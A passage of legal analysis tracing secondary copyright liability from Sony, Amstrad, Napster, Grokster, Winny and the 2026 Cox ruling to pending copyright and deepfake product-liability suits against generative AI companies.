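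The deeper disagreement was about who should bear the risk while a technology's effects are unknown. The majority required the studios to show that harm from private copying was likely. Blackmun thought a reasonable possibility of harm should suffice when the copying brought no wider public benefit, because proof might be impossible while the technology was new. He also accused the majority of confusing liability with remedy, since a court could hold Sony liable and still leave the Betamax on sale, for instance by ordering Sony to pay a continuing royalty. Austria and West Germany already imposed royalties on manufacturers of copying products.

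### Twin-deck recorders in Britain

British judges also protected the seller, but without applying a test of lawful use. Amstrad made a tape recorder with two cassette decks that could copy one tape onto another at high speed. The retailer Dixons sold it. The record industry's trade body argued that making such a machine was unlawful, or at least that Amstrad must not advertise it in a way that encouraged copying.

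In *C.B.S. Songs Ltd v Amstrad Consumer Electronics Plc* (1988), decided by the House of Lords, Lord Templeman explained why the industry had sued the manufacturer. Home copiers were almost impossible to detect, and suing one successfully would do little to deter the others. Each could copy a £5 or £10 recording for less than £1. Templeman cited estimates that shops had sold 40 million recordings and about 70 million blank tapes in 1984, and said there would now be two infringing copies for every authorised one. That ratio assumes people used nearly every blank tape to infringe, and some for more than one recording.

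The lower courts had disagreed about the same machines. In *Amstrad Consumer Electronics Plc v British Phonographic Industry Limited*, a High Court judge held in June 1985 that Amstrad was authorising infringement. That October the Court of Appeal held that Amstrad was not itself an infringer, even if it knew and intended that buyers would infringe. Like Stevens, the appeal judges drew on patent cases.

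The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, also found for Amstrad. The Copyright Act 1956 covered anyone who infringed copyright or who "authorises another person" to do so. According to SCL's *Copyright Infringement in the Digital Society*, it was "statistically certain" that most of the machines would be used to infringe, but selling a machine that makes copying easier did not authorise it. Authorising an act means granting, or claiming to grant, the right to do it, and Amstrad had done neither. It also had not persuaded particular buyers to infringe.

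On this approach the proportion of lawful use hardly matters. A seller who knows that most customers will break the law is still not liable, as long as it does not purport to give them permission, persuade them to do it or join them in a common plan. Amstrad might have fared worse under Blackmun's test, although "most" is still some way short of that test's threshold of "virtually all".

The UK Supreme Court criticised part of Templeman's reasoning in the 2024 trade mark case *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed*. According to *The Mental Element of Accessory Liability in Tort* (2025), the court held that someone who helps to bring about another's wrong is liable only if he knows the essential facts that make it wrongful. For those who merely assist, it kept the further requirement of a common plan, perhaps hinting that a later court might reconsider it. Under British law, a seller's liability still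 depends on what he knew and did, and the product's capabilities are at most evidence of that.

### Whether the rule helped innovation

Technology companies came to treat *Sony* as a safe harbour, a rule that let them design products without first asking copyright owners. The trial judge in the case observed that typewriters, cameras and photocopiers all contribute to infringement in a technical sense, and that commerce would suffer if their makers were liable whenever they could have guessed that some buyer would infringe. Stevens quoted a warning from an old patent case that such liability would "block the wheels of commerce". The argument for the rule is that it is predictable, because an engineer can tell at the design stage whether a product has a lawful use but cannot know what all its buyers will do with it.

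Peter Menell and David Nimmer, two American copyright scholars, have attacked both the rule's origins and its reputation. In *Unwinding Sony* they object that the Court took the rule from patent law while barely considering the text or legislative history of the copyright statute, which Congress had recently overhauled. Blackmun had similarly noted that nobody mentioned the staple-article doctrine as relevant to copyright during the long revision of the Act.

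Their second criticism bears more directly on innovation. In *Legal Realism in Action* (2007), Menell and Nimmer examined later cases, statutes and technology companies' decisions, and found a wide gap between the safe harbour people imagined and the protection companies had in practice. They argue that the law mostly followed the ordinary principles of tort, the branch of law that deals with compensation for wrongs. If so, the rule can't be given much credit for the products that followed it. Menell had begun this re-examination in *Indirect Copyright Liability* (2005), which grew out of a brief he filed in the file-sharing case *Grokster*, so it started partly as advocacy.

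Companies that relied on the *Sony* safe harbour did have the support of at least one important court for a time. Post, Bridy and Sandefur recount in *Nice Questions Unanswered* that, before the Supreme Court took up *Grokster*, the federal appeals court held that the *Sony* doctrine shielded the distributors of file-sharing software.

The Betamax is weaker evidence for the rule than the rule's supporters tend to assume. Sony developed it and sold it in large numbers before the Supreme Court ruled, and kept selling it after losing in the appeals court. Films on cassette later became a major business for the studios that had sued, but those studios had never objected to recorders without tuners, which could play bought or rented tapes. Fewer people might have bought a machine that could not record television, though, so the rental business might have grown more slowly. The appeals court had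 also suggested a royalty instead of a ban. If Sony had lost, the realistic result may therefore have been a slightly more expensive Betamax, with part of the price going to copyright owners. Most EU countries took a similar approach to audio by putting a levy on blank tapes.

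## File-sharing software and the Cox ruling of 2026

Most Betamax owners recorded programmes lawfully, so in *Sony* the US Supreme Court could protect the machine without deciding how to treat a product used mainly to break the law. Courts faced that question from about 2000 because of file-sharing software, which let people copy files from one another's computers over the internet. Most of what they copied was music or film they had not paid for.

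The copyright owners relied on two forms of secondary liability. Contributory infringement covers those who help or encourage someone else to infringe. Vicarious liability covers those who profit directly from infringement that they have the right and ability to stop, whether or not they know about it.

### Napster and the central index

Napster gave away a program called MusicShare. A user put songs in a folder, and the program sent the file names, but not the songs, to Napster's servers. The servers kept a directory of the shared files on the computers connected at that moment. When another user typed in an artist or title, a server listed the matches. Once the user chose a file, the server passed on the internet address of the computer that held it, and the song went directly from that computer to the user's.

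In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted a finding that as much as 87 per cent of the files on Napster might be copyrighted. The record companies suing Napster owned or administered more than 70 per cent of the files. Napster argued that many users were only sampling songs before buying them or downloading songs they already owned on CD, but the court rejected both defences.

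Napster kept an index of music files but stored none of the music, and its liability depended on that index. According to law professor Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the court allowed contributory liability only if Napster had reasonable knowledge of specific infringing files, knew or should have known that they were available on its system, and failed to act to stop them spreading. Napster could also be vicariously liable if it did not use its ability to patrol the system, since it could search its index for infringing songs and bar the people who shared them.

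This test left room for the *Sony* rule but made it much less useful to a company that runs a service. Napster could not defend itself by pointing to lawful uses once the record companies had told it about particular files. The court found that the record companies would probably win at trial, but narrowed the lower court's injunction to try to fit it to the wrong. Napster still could not comply, and shut down. Users chose the names of their own files and sometimes misspelled them, so a search by name would always miss some. An order about infringing songs therefore also ended the service for musicians who wanted people to share their work.

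### Aimster and the encrypted service

John Deep's Aimster worked through instant messaging, chiefly AOL's. Users could name "buddies" to exchange files with, and if they named nobody, everyone on the system became a buddy. Aimster's server searched the computers of connected users and matched requests to files, so Aimster kept the central role that had made Napster liable. But Deep's software encrypted what users sent each other, so he argued that he could not know which songs they copied.

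Posner (2003), then a federal appeals judge in Chicago, treated this as wilful blindness in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*. The law treats someone who strongly suspects wrongdoing and arranges not to learn the details as if they knew them. Posner acknowledged that encryption protects privacy, and that a company offering encrypted messaging is not liable just because some customers use it to infringe.

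Each side had proposed a simple rule, and Posner rejected both. The record companies argued that *Sony* protects only products, and that a service provider is liable if it knows of infringement. Posner replied that this rule could shut down AOL's messaging service, whose users also sent copyrighted files. Aimster argued that it was not liable because its system could be used lawfully. Posner objected that this would protect a seller even if its customers did nothing but infringe. He wrote that a shopkeeper who sells slinky dresses is not an accomplice to prostitution, even if he knows that some of his customers are prostitutes. But the owner of a massage parlour is an accomplice if he knows that his staff sell only sex, even though they could give massages.

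Under Posner's own test, a court first estimates how much lawful and unlawful use a service gets, based on probable uses rather than conceivable ones. He listed five possible lawful uses of Aimster, such as swapping songs by new bands that had waived their copyright, but found no evidence of any of them. Even where lawful uses exist, a provider whose service supports substantial infringement must show that it would have been "disproportionately costly" to eliminate or greatly reduce the infringement. Aimster failed this requirement too, because it had not shown that hiding users' activity from the company added important value or saved much money.

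The second part of this test deals with redesign, which the *Sony* majority had not addressed, and puts the burden of proof on the provider. It might have become a general standard for dual-use software, but *Aimster* was too easy a case to establish one. The company's tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples. Its only income came from a club whose members paid $4.95 a month to download the 40 most popular songs with a single click. Princeton CITP's *Aimster Loses* observed that the court seemed unimpressed with the company's lawyers, who had offered no evidence on important factual questions. A better-prepared company with some real lawful use would have learned little from the decision about its own liability.

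### Grokster and inducement

Grokster and StreamCast distributed file-sharing software that worked without a central index. On FastTrack, the network Grokster's software used, some users' computers acted as "supernodes" that kept temporary lists of the files on computers connected to them. StreamCast's program, Morpheus, passed searches from one user's computer to the next. Searches and files did not travel through either company's servers, so neither company knew when someone copied a particular song. The companies also could not stop the copying once they had distributed the software.

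Film and record companies hired a statistician, who found that nearly 90 per cent of the files available on FastTrack were copyrighted. Grokster and StreamCast, which distributed the file-sharing software, disputed his method. His figure also covered the files on offer rather than those people downloaded, and nobody could say how often users copied something lawfully. But the two distributors conceded that most downloads infringed copyright. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software, and they shared billions of files a month.

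The Ninth Circuit ruled for the software companies in 2004, reasoning that their programs were capable of substantial lawful use and that, without a central server, the companies did not know of specific infringements while they could still act on them. The Congressional Research Service describes the case as the first about music piracy on file-sharing networks in which a court shielded the software companies.

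The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2005. Justice David Souter's opinion adopted a rule on inducement, which means actively encouraging others to break the law with one's product. Under this rule, anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement if clear statements or other active steps show that object. Souter read *Sony* as barring courts from inferring a bad purpose merely because a product can be used to infringe and its seller knows that people use it that way. Courts may still consider other evidence of the seller's intent.

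Souter emphasized three features of the evidence. One was that both companies had pursued Napster's former users. StreamCast gave away a program compatible with Napster to reach them, and drafted an advertisement asking where the users had gone "when the lights went off at Napster". Grokster put codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find it. The record did not establish whether StreamCast ever published its advertisements, but Souter thought they revealed the company's purpose either way.

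Another feature was that neither company had tried to develop a filter. StreamCast had turned down an offer of help with monitoring and blocked the internet addresses of organisations it believed were trying to monitor infringement on its network. The last feature was that both companies gave the software away and sold advertising that appeared while people used it, so they earned more as use grew, and most of the use was infringing.

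The evidence about filters and advertising could not have decided the case alone. In a footnote, Souter wrote that without other evidence of intent, a court could not hold a company liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its device had substantial lawful uses. He said much the same about advertising income. He also protected ordinary technical support and product updates from liability, but he held it against both companies that they had helped users who asked how to play copyrighted films.

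Because liability for inducement depends on purpose, two companies could distribute identical software and only one be liable. The liable company's wrongdoing still includes distributing the program as well as advertising it. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without finding the defendants liable, but it strongly indicated how those courts should rule.

### How much lawful use is enough

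The copyright owners had also asked the Court to rule that *Sony* does not protect a product used "principally" to infringe. Souter saw no need to decide that. Six justices discussed the question anyway in two concurring opinions and split three to three.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Anthony Kennedy, thought the companies had not shown enough lawful use to win without a trial. Their evidence was mostly general statements and anecdotes. For example, the film archivist Richard Prelinger had declared that he welcomed people sharing his films through Grokster, but said under questioning that he did not understand what Grokster was. Ginsburg added that even a large number of lawful copies might be a trivial share of the total. She also objected that the lower courts had confused the benefits of file-sharing technology in general with the uses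 of these two programs. In her view, a company relying on future uses would need evidence that substantial lawful uses had a reasonable prospect of developing.

Breyer (2005), in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, reached the opposite result from the same record. Justices John Paul Stevens, who had written *Sony*, and Sandra Day O'Connor joined him. The copyright owners' own expert had classed 75 per cent of the files as infringing and another 15 per cent as likely to be. That left about 10 per cent, close to the roughly 9 per cent of Betamax recordings that copyright owners had authorised. Breyer conceded that 10 per cent might be too little if it could never grow. But he took the word "capable" to mean that a court could consider plausible future uses, and he expected people to share more research, podcasts, free software and broadcasters' archives.

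The comparison with the Betamax makes Grokster look better than it should, because the 9 per cent figure for the Betamax leaves out unauthorised time-shifting, which was also lawful. Breyer answered that the *Sony* majority had treated the authorised recordings as sufficient on their own. The two figures also measure different things, since the Betamax figure is a share of the recordings people made and the Grokster figure is a share of the files they could have copied.

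Breyer argued more convincingly that a stricter test would burden inventors. They would have to prepare business plans and market forecasts for a judge who might disagree with them years later, and a wrong guess could bring damages of up to $30,000 for each work infringed. He also doubted that judges could settle the technical questions. The copyright owners said it was easy to filter infringing files, while Grokster and several apparently disinterested computer scientists disagreed. Under Breyer's reading of *Sony*, a judge usually doesn't have to decide which side is right.

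### Winny and criminal liability in Japan

Japanese prosecutors charged the author of a similar program with a crime. Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, released Winny anonymously in 2002. The program needed no central server. It encrypted files and passed them through other users' computers, which made it hard to tell who had first supplied them. Police arrested two users for sharing games and films, and in 2004 they arrested Kaneko for assisting those two users.

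The Kyoto District Court convicted him in 2006 and fined him 1.5 million yen. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009, holding that a person who supplies software is guilty only if he recommends it solely or mainly for illegal use. That standard is close to inducement. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by four votes to one on 19 December 2011, but thought the High Court's standard was too narrow.

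Under the Supreme Court's standard, someone who supplies software with both lawful and unlawful uses can be guilty in two situations. In the first, he knows of a specific infringement that somebody is about to commit with the software, and accepts it. In the second, it is highly probable, given the nature of the software, how people actually use it and how he supplies it, that more than an exceptional few recipients will infringe, and he knows and accepts that. Knowing generally that some people may misuse the software is not enough.

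The court found that Winny met the objective part of the second standard. About 40 per cent of the files on the network appeared to be copyrighted works shared without permission. But the majority was not satisfied that Kaneko had recognised and accepted widespread infringement. He had repeatedly warned users not to infringe copyright and presented the program as a technical experiment. The dissenting judge thought he had understood well enough what people were doing with it.

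The objective threshold is much lower in Japan than in America. Infringement by "more than an exceptional few" is enough to meet it, whereas Breyer would have required almost exclusive misuse. A program could therefore pass the American test of lawful use and still expose its author to prosecution in Japan, where only his state of mind would protect him. Kaneko also waited more than seven years after his arrest to be acquitted, without knowing whether publishing his program was a crime.

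### Cox and the internet connection

Cox Communications, the company in the next American case, supplies internet access and did not make file-sharing software. It has about six million subscribers, according to the National Law Review. In 2013 and 2014, record companies including Sony Music had the firm MarkMonitor look for infringement by people using BitTorrent, another method of sharing files. MarkMonitor traced the sharing to internet addresses and sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox could match an address to an account, but not to a particular person in the household.

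Cox's policy allowed thirteen strikes, beginning with polite requests and ending with termination. Over the two years, it terminated 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The record companies sued in 2018. In 2019, a Virginia jury found that Cox had acted wilfully (Stohr, 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). It awarded the companies $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

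In 2024 the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the finding of vicarious liability because subscribers paid Cox a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, so Cox did not profit directly from infringement. The court upheld the finding of contributory infringement and ordered a new trial on damages. It reasoned that the jury had seen evidence of more than a failure to act, because Cox had traced repeated infringement to particular accounts and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue.

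The Supreme Court reversed that judgment on 25 March 2026. All nine justices agreed on the result, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them. He held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can show that intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is "tailored to that infringement". Thomas defined a tailored service as one not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses, which makes failing the *Sony* test a ground for liability.

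Cox had done neither. It had not promoted infringement and had discouraged it by sending warnings and suspending and closing accounts. People also use internet access for many lawful purposes. Thomas wrote that Congress normally creates secondary liability expressly, and that the Court was unwilling to extend it beyond its precedents.

Ochoa points out that earlier decisions recognised both routes to liability but did not make them the only ones. He also finds that the opinion does not account for the difference between a product and a service. Unlike a Betamax seller, Cox dealt with its customers every month and could learn which accounts infringed. The majority answered that knowledge alone does not prove intent, but Ochoa thinks the harder question was whether a company must end a continuing relationship when it learns that a specific customer will infringe again.

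The word "tailored" may also cause problems. Thomas cited Ginsburg's *Grokster* concurrence for it, but Ginsburg did not use the word there. Tailoring ordinarily means fitting something to a purpose, while Thomas's definition concerns what else the service can do. Suppose a programmer builds an application for pirating films and never advertises it, and a tenth of its users share home videos. The programmer tailored it to infringement in the ordinary sense, but under Thomas's definition the result depends on whether a tenth is "substantial". Ginsburg and Breyer disagreed about almost exactly that question in 2005, and *Cox* did not settle it, because internet access clearly has substantial lawful uses.

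### The concurrence and the older tests

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other routes to liability open. She preferred the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a person who helps someone else commit a wrong is liable if they intend it to succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intent from knowledge, if the defendant acted while substantially certain of the consequences.

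Sotomayor concluded that the record companies failed this test too, because Cox did not know enough about who was infringing. After three notices about a family's connection, Cox might expect more infringement from that address, but it would not know which member of the household was responsible, or whether a neighbour was using the Wi-Fi. It knew even less about who was using its connections to universities, hospitals, military bases and smaller internet companies. Under Sotomayor's approach, a service with separate accounts for identified individuals might be liable on evidence that would not be enough to hold Cox liable.

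She also warned that internet companies with no realistic prospect of liability would have little reason to meet the conditions of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The Act protects companies from liability if they meet those conditions, which include having a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers. Thomas replied that the Act creates defences and does not make anyone liable. The Act does not impose the duty that the record companies wanted, but Congress probably expected the risk of liability to persuade companies to cooperate.

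Lower courts had used a broader test since 1971, when an appeals court held that anyone who knows of infringing activity and "induces, causes or materially contributes" to it is liable. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes how the appeals courts developed this test in different ways. The Ninth Circuit, for instance, asked whether a computer operator knew of specific infringing material and failed to take simple measures against it. After *Cox*, knowledge combined with material contribution is no longer enough for liability. Posner's cost test does not fit either of the two remaining routes. In Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, the law professor Justin Hughes doubts that a wilful-blindness standard would survive.

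The outcomes of the older cases would mostly stand. Aimster's tutorial and the advertising aimed at Napster's users are still evidence of inducement. But the contributory claim against Napster depended on what the company knew and did not do, so the record companies would now need evidence that Napster encouraged infringement. Otherwise they would have to rely on vicarious liability, which the Court did not address in *Cox*.

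The ruling affected other cases within two weeks. On 6 April the Supreme Court set aside a judgment against another internet provider, Grande, and told the appeals court to reconsider it. Copyright owners are likely to argue that specific knowledge is itself evidence of inducement, and Ochoa reports that one court has already distinguished *Cox* on grounds he considers weak. Congress could also write a broader standard into the Copyright Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that Congress might define material contribution or specify what knowledge a defendant must have. For now, the ruling makes it harder to sue the makers of any tool that only some customers misuse, including AI companies.

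### What the cases did to product design

Napster's index made the service fast and easy to use, and it also let the company block songs. Once that ability became a ground for liability, a cautious engineer had reason to leave it out. Grokster and StreamCast did so, and won in two courts before losing in the Supreme Court. The test was meant to make companies use the control they had, but it encouraged Napster's successors to build networks they couldn't control, which were harder for anyone to police.

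Posner's ruling on wilful blindness reduced the benefit of such designs, at least where the designer had no other good reason for the feature. A messaging company can explain why it encrypts private conversations, but Deep found it harder to explain why a service built around the 40 most popular songs needed to hide its users' activity from itself. The distinction is sensible, but it requires a court to decide why an engineer chose a feature, and many features have several purposes. Removing a central server, for example, saves money and avoids a single point of failure, but it also prevents the company from seeing what users copy.

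After *Grokster*, what a company said about its product mattered as much as how the product worked. A distributor had good reason to avoid a name that recalled Napster, to keep hit songs out of its demonstrations, and to watch what executives wrote in emails. This protects discreet companies as well as honest ones, because a company that wants infringing customers but has careful lawyers may leave little evidence. It still has to attract those customers, so inducement liability reaches more companies than might be expected. But people can also recommend a program to one another without its author's help. Winny, for example, spread widely in Japan even though its author, Kaneko, told people not to use it unlawfully.

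Companies had little incentive to filter and sometimes had a reason not to. Under Souter's footnote, a company with a substantial lawful market had no general duty to build a filter, though having one would help to rebut a claim of inducement. Under the knowledge test, a company that monitored its users also risked learning about specific infringements and becoming liable for them. After *Cox*, a provider can investigate misuse without creating a contributory claim against itself, but it is also under much less pressure to act on what it finds. Thomas counted Cox's warnings and terminations in its favour, even though the company had terminated only 32 accounts in two years.

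How a company charges can also affect its liability. Cox escaped vicarious liability because it charged a flat fee, whereas Aimster's club charged for access to hit songs, and Grokster's advertising income rose with each hour of use. Ochoa expects some courts to find that services funded by advertising profit directly from infringement. A designer who wanted to avoid liability would therefore sell a broad service at a fixed price and leave out any feature that appeals mainly to infringers.

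Decentralisation also changed whom copyright owners could usefully sue. Napster could have removed a single song from its index. By 2013 people were sharing files through BitTorrent, which works with many programs and does not depend on one company's index. The record companies turned to the internet provider, whose main sanction was to cut off everyone using the connection.

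## How far the copyright cases apply to generative models

After *Cox*, an American company that sells a tool with substantial lawful uses is not contributorily liable for its customers' copyright infringement unless it encouraged them. Every general-purpose image model has such uses, so if courts treated the model like a video recorder, its provider would face little risk of liability to copyright owners. The comparison is popular. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*, for example, discusses image generators under the heading "The Modern Day Betamax". The comparison holds in one respect, because the user of either machine chooses whether to make something lawful.

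### A recorder and a generator

When someone types a few words into a generator, the model supplies most of the content of a new picture, whereas a Betamax recorded only what a broadcaster had sent. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), they allege that its pictures of their characters often include costumes and backgrounds that the user never asked for. A company whose model draws a recognisable Spider-Man for someone who typed only the name looks less like Sony than like the *Ben Hur* producer in Stevens's comparison, who supplied the story.

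Photo editing is an intermediate case. In nudification, for example, the user supplies a real woman's face and the model supplies a body, and the picture harms her because it combines the two.

A company that hosts a model also keeps control over how it is used, which Sony gave up when it sold a video recorder. Even Napster had less control, because the songs never passed through its servers. Releasing a model's weights is more like selling a recorder. It weakens the argument based on control but not the argument based on content, because the developer still supplied whatever the weights contribute to a picture.

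The reasons for the *Sony* rule also apply only partly to generative models. Stevens wanted to keep copyright owners from extending their monopoly to video recorders. That concern doesn't arise when a woman sues over a nudified photograph, because she has no such monopoly. The argument that inventors cannot predict what buyers will do with a product applies at least as strongly to AI developers.

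These decisions do not bind legislatures. Within constitutional limits such as free speech, a legislature may ban a tool even if its seller would win under *Sony*, *Grokster* and *Cox*. The cases are mainly useful to legislative drafters as a record of how each test worked once companies and their lawyers had adapted to it.

### Claims against AI companies since Cox

*Cox* has most weakened claims that a chatbot company knew its users would infringe. Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees newspapers' suits against OpenAI in New York, let such a claim proceed in April 2025. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that he relied on the newspapers' many examples of infringing outputs, including more than 100 pages from The New York Times, and on allegations that infringement by users was widely publicised. After *Cox*, OpenAI asked for judgment on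 the claim, and the Times dropped it. Concord Music had already dropped its secondary claims against Anthropic, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026).

The Times tried to replace the lost claim with one that fitted *Cox*. It alleged that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI and designed it to train OpenAI's models, which would make the platform a service "tailored" to infringement. Stein refused permission in August because the newspapers had not shown good cause to amend their complaints, so the theory remains largely untested. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that he also dismissed their older claims with prejudice, which means they cannot bring them again. He left another publisher,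 Ziff Davis, free to return with claims about newer models, including GPT-5.

A tailoring claim did survive against NVIDIA. Authors alleged that its toolkit for training language models included scripts that downloaded a dataset containing pirated books and prepared it for training. NVIDIA replied that the toolkit was a general-purpose platform, like Cox's internet service. But the authors had challenged only the scripts, and in May 2026 a federal judge in California found it plausible that the scripts had no lawful use, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026). The result depended on treating the scripts, rather than the whole toolkit, as the product. A statute must likewise specify whether it covers an entire general-purpose photo editor or only the editor's feature for undressing people.

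On 22 May Judge Stanley Blumenfeld let both the direct and the contributory claims in the MiniMax case proceed, though one of the defendants had relied on *Cox* in asking the court to dismiss the case. He allowed the contributory claims because MiniMax's advertising could amount to inducement. The company promoted Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used generated clips of the studios' characters in its marketing. It also sponsored tutorials, and one suggested scene, according to the law firm Offit Kurman, was "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park".

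Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are also suing Midjourney, another image generator, in a harder case. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports that Midjourney asked for judgment in July, arguing that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement. The studios answered that *Cox* leaves claims of intentional promotion open, and Midjourney filed its reply on 25 August. A ruling for Midjourney would suggest that a generator company can avoid inducement liability by keeping famous characters out of its advertisements, even if its model produces images of them.

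A ruling against X, though not about AI, matters for any provider that hosts a model. A photographer had sent X more than 100 notices about specific pictures and alleged that it did nothing. The judge let his claims proceed and distinguished *Cox* in a footnote, because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's holding that knowledge alone does not prove intent. All these decisions came before trial, when judges must assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true.

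### When the provider is the direct wrongdoer

*Cox* protects a company from liability for what its customers do, but not for copying the company does itself. Direct infringement requires no intent to infringe.

AI companies may copy works when they collect training data. In *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, federal judge Lee (2026) allowed two adult-film producers to pursue allegations that Meta had used BitTorrent to download their films for training. Meta is in the position of the file-sharer in that suit, and it cannot answer the claim that it downloaded films without paying by pointing to its model's lawful uses.

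Outputs are more difficult, because American courts generally hold a person directly liable for a copy only if that person's own conduct caused it. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York applied this principle to the cable company Cablevision, which ran what was in effect a hosted Betamax. Subscribers chose programmes from home, and Cablevision kept the recordings on its own computers. The court held that the subscriber who pressed the button made the copy. By the same reasoning, the person who types a prompt makes the picture. But a Cablevision subscriber got back the existing programme they had chosen, whereas a generator fills in most of the picture itself. Blumenfeld found the studios' direct infringement claims plausible partly because their lawyers' tests suggested that Hailuo readily produces infringing images.

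European courts have been more willing to hold the provider responsible. In England, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, and won only a narrow part of its claim, concerning trade marks in generated pictures. The High Court held Stability responsible, rather than the users who typed the prompts. According to University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026), the court reasoned that Stability had chosen the training data and built and operated the system, and that a prompt only set off processes Stability had created. CMS reports that a Munich court reached the same conclusion about OpenAI a week later, when it rejected the argument that users alone are responsible for what they generate.

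This reasoning could make some capability-based prohibitions unnecessary. If the company running a generator is legally the maker of each picture, a law against making intimate images without consent might already apply to the company, depending on what the law requires it to know or intend. The reasoning is weaker for open-weight models, because the developer chose the training data but somebody else operates the system.

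### Whether a model contains what it can reproduce

A developer that releases weights might directly infringe copyright in another way if the weights contain copies of protected works. Distributing the weights would then distribute the works, even if nobody prompted the model. In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions on whether weights contain such copies.

Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court accepted that Stability had used copies of Getty's pictures to make the model, but held that this did not make the model a copy. The judge found that the weights were numbers produced by training and did not store the pictures. Sidley's *UK First Copyright vs AI Decision* (2025) quotes her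 statement that Stable Diffusion "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of them.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich because ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics. The court found that nobody had to trick the model into producing them, and concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models". According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the judges thought that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail". They held that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both in the model and in its answers.

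The English judge considered the nature of the model's weights, while the Munich judges looked at its output. The facts also differed, since GEMA could point to lyrics that the model produced on request, and Getty's claim about the model did not rest on recovering its photographs from the weights. Models memorise some of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried to recover 350,000 of the most frequently repeated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and obtained about a hundred near-copies. The same model may therefore hold one work and not another, and the Munich approach at least gives a court a way to check whether it holds a particular work.

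Both cases went to appeal. The English judge gave Getty permission to appeal because "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on what an infringing copy is. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists that appeal as pending.

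The EU's highest court may not soon settle the disagreement between the London and Munich courts. Its first case on generative AI is a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google over the Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), written by the court's adviser, recommended on 3 November that the judges refuse to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. If the judges follow this advice, resolving the disagreement will have to wait for another case.

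The Munich judgment resembles a capability test, because the court inferred what the model contained from its output in response to simple prompts. But the judgment covers only material that was in the training data. A nudified picture of a particular woman is a new image, so under either court's reasoning, a model that can generate it does not contain it. A legislature that wants to ban a model for what it could create therefore has to say so expressly.

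### Design defects and the suits against xAI

Victims of Grok's sexual images have mostly relied on product liability, the law under which makers pay for injuries caused by defective products. In many American states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk at acceptable cost, and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts in some states instead consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

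Lawful use plays a different role in product liability than in *Sony*, where one substantial lawful use protects the seller. Suppose a filter would stop 95 of every 100 requests to undress a real person, but would also wrongly refuse one in 200 swimwear advertisements and slow every picture by a second. A jury would weigh those losses against the injuries the filter would have prevented. The generator's millions of lawful pictures would count only to the extent that the filter blocked or delayed them. Posner's test in *Aimster* was similar, but it put the burden of proof on the provider, whereas in product liability the injured person usually has to prove that the safer design was feasible.

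Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists defective design, defective marketing and negligence among her claims. A proposed class action followed in California on 23 January. Its central allegation is that xAI failed to add safeguards that would have prevented the sexual deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

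The plaintiffs have good evidence that a safer design was possible, because competitors already had stricter filters and the company restricted Grok in January, within days of the scandal. But in federal court they may not use those restrictions to prove that the earlier design was defective. The rules of evidence bar using repairs made after an injury as proof of a defect, so that companies are not afraid to make them. Plaintiffs may use the restrictions to show that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes it.

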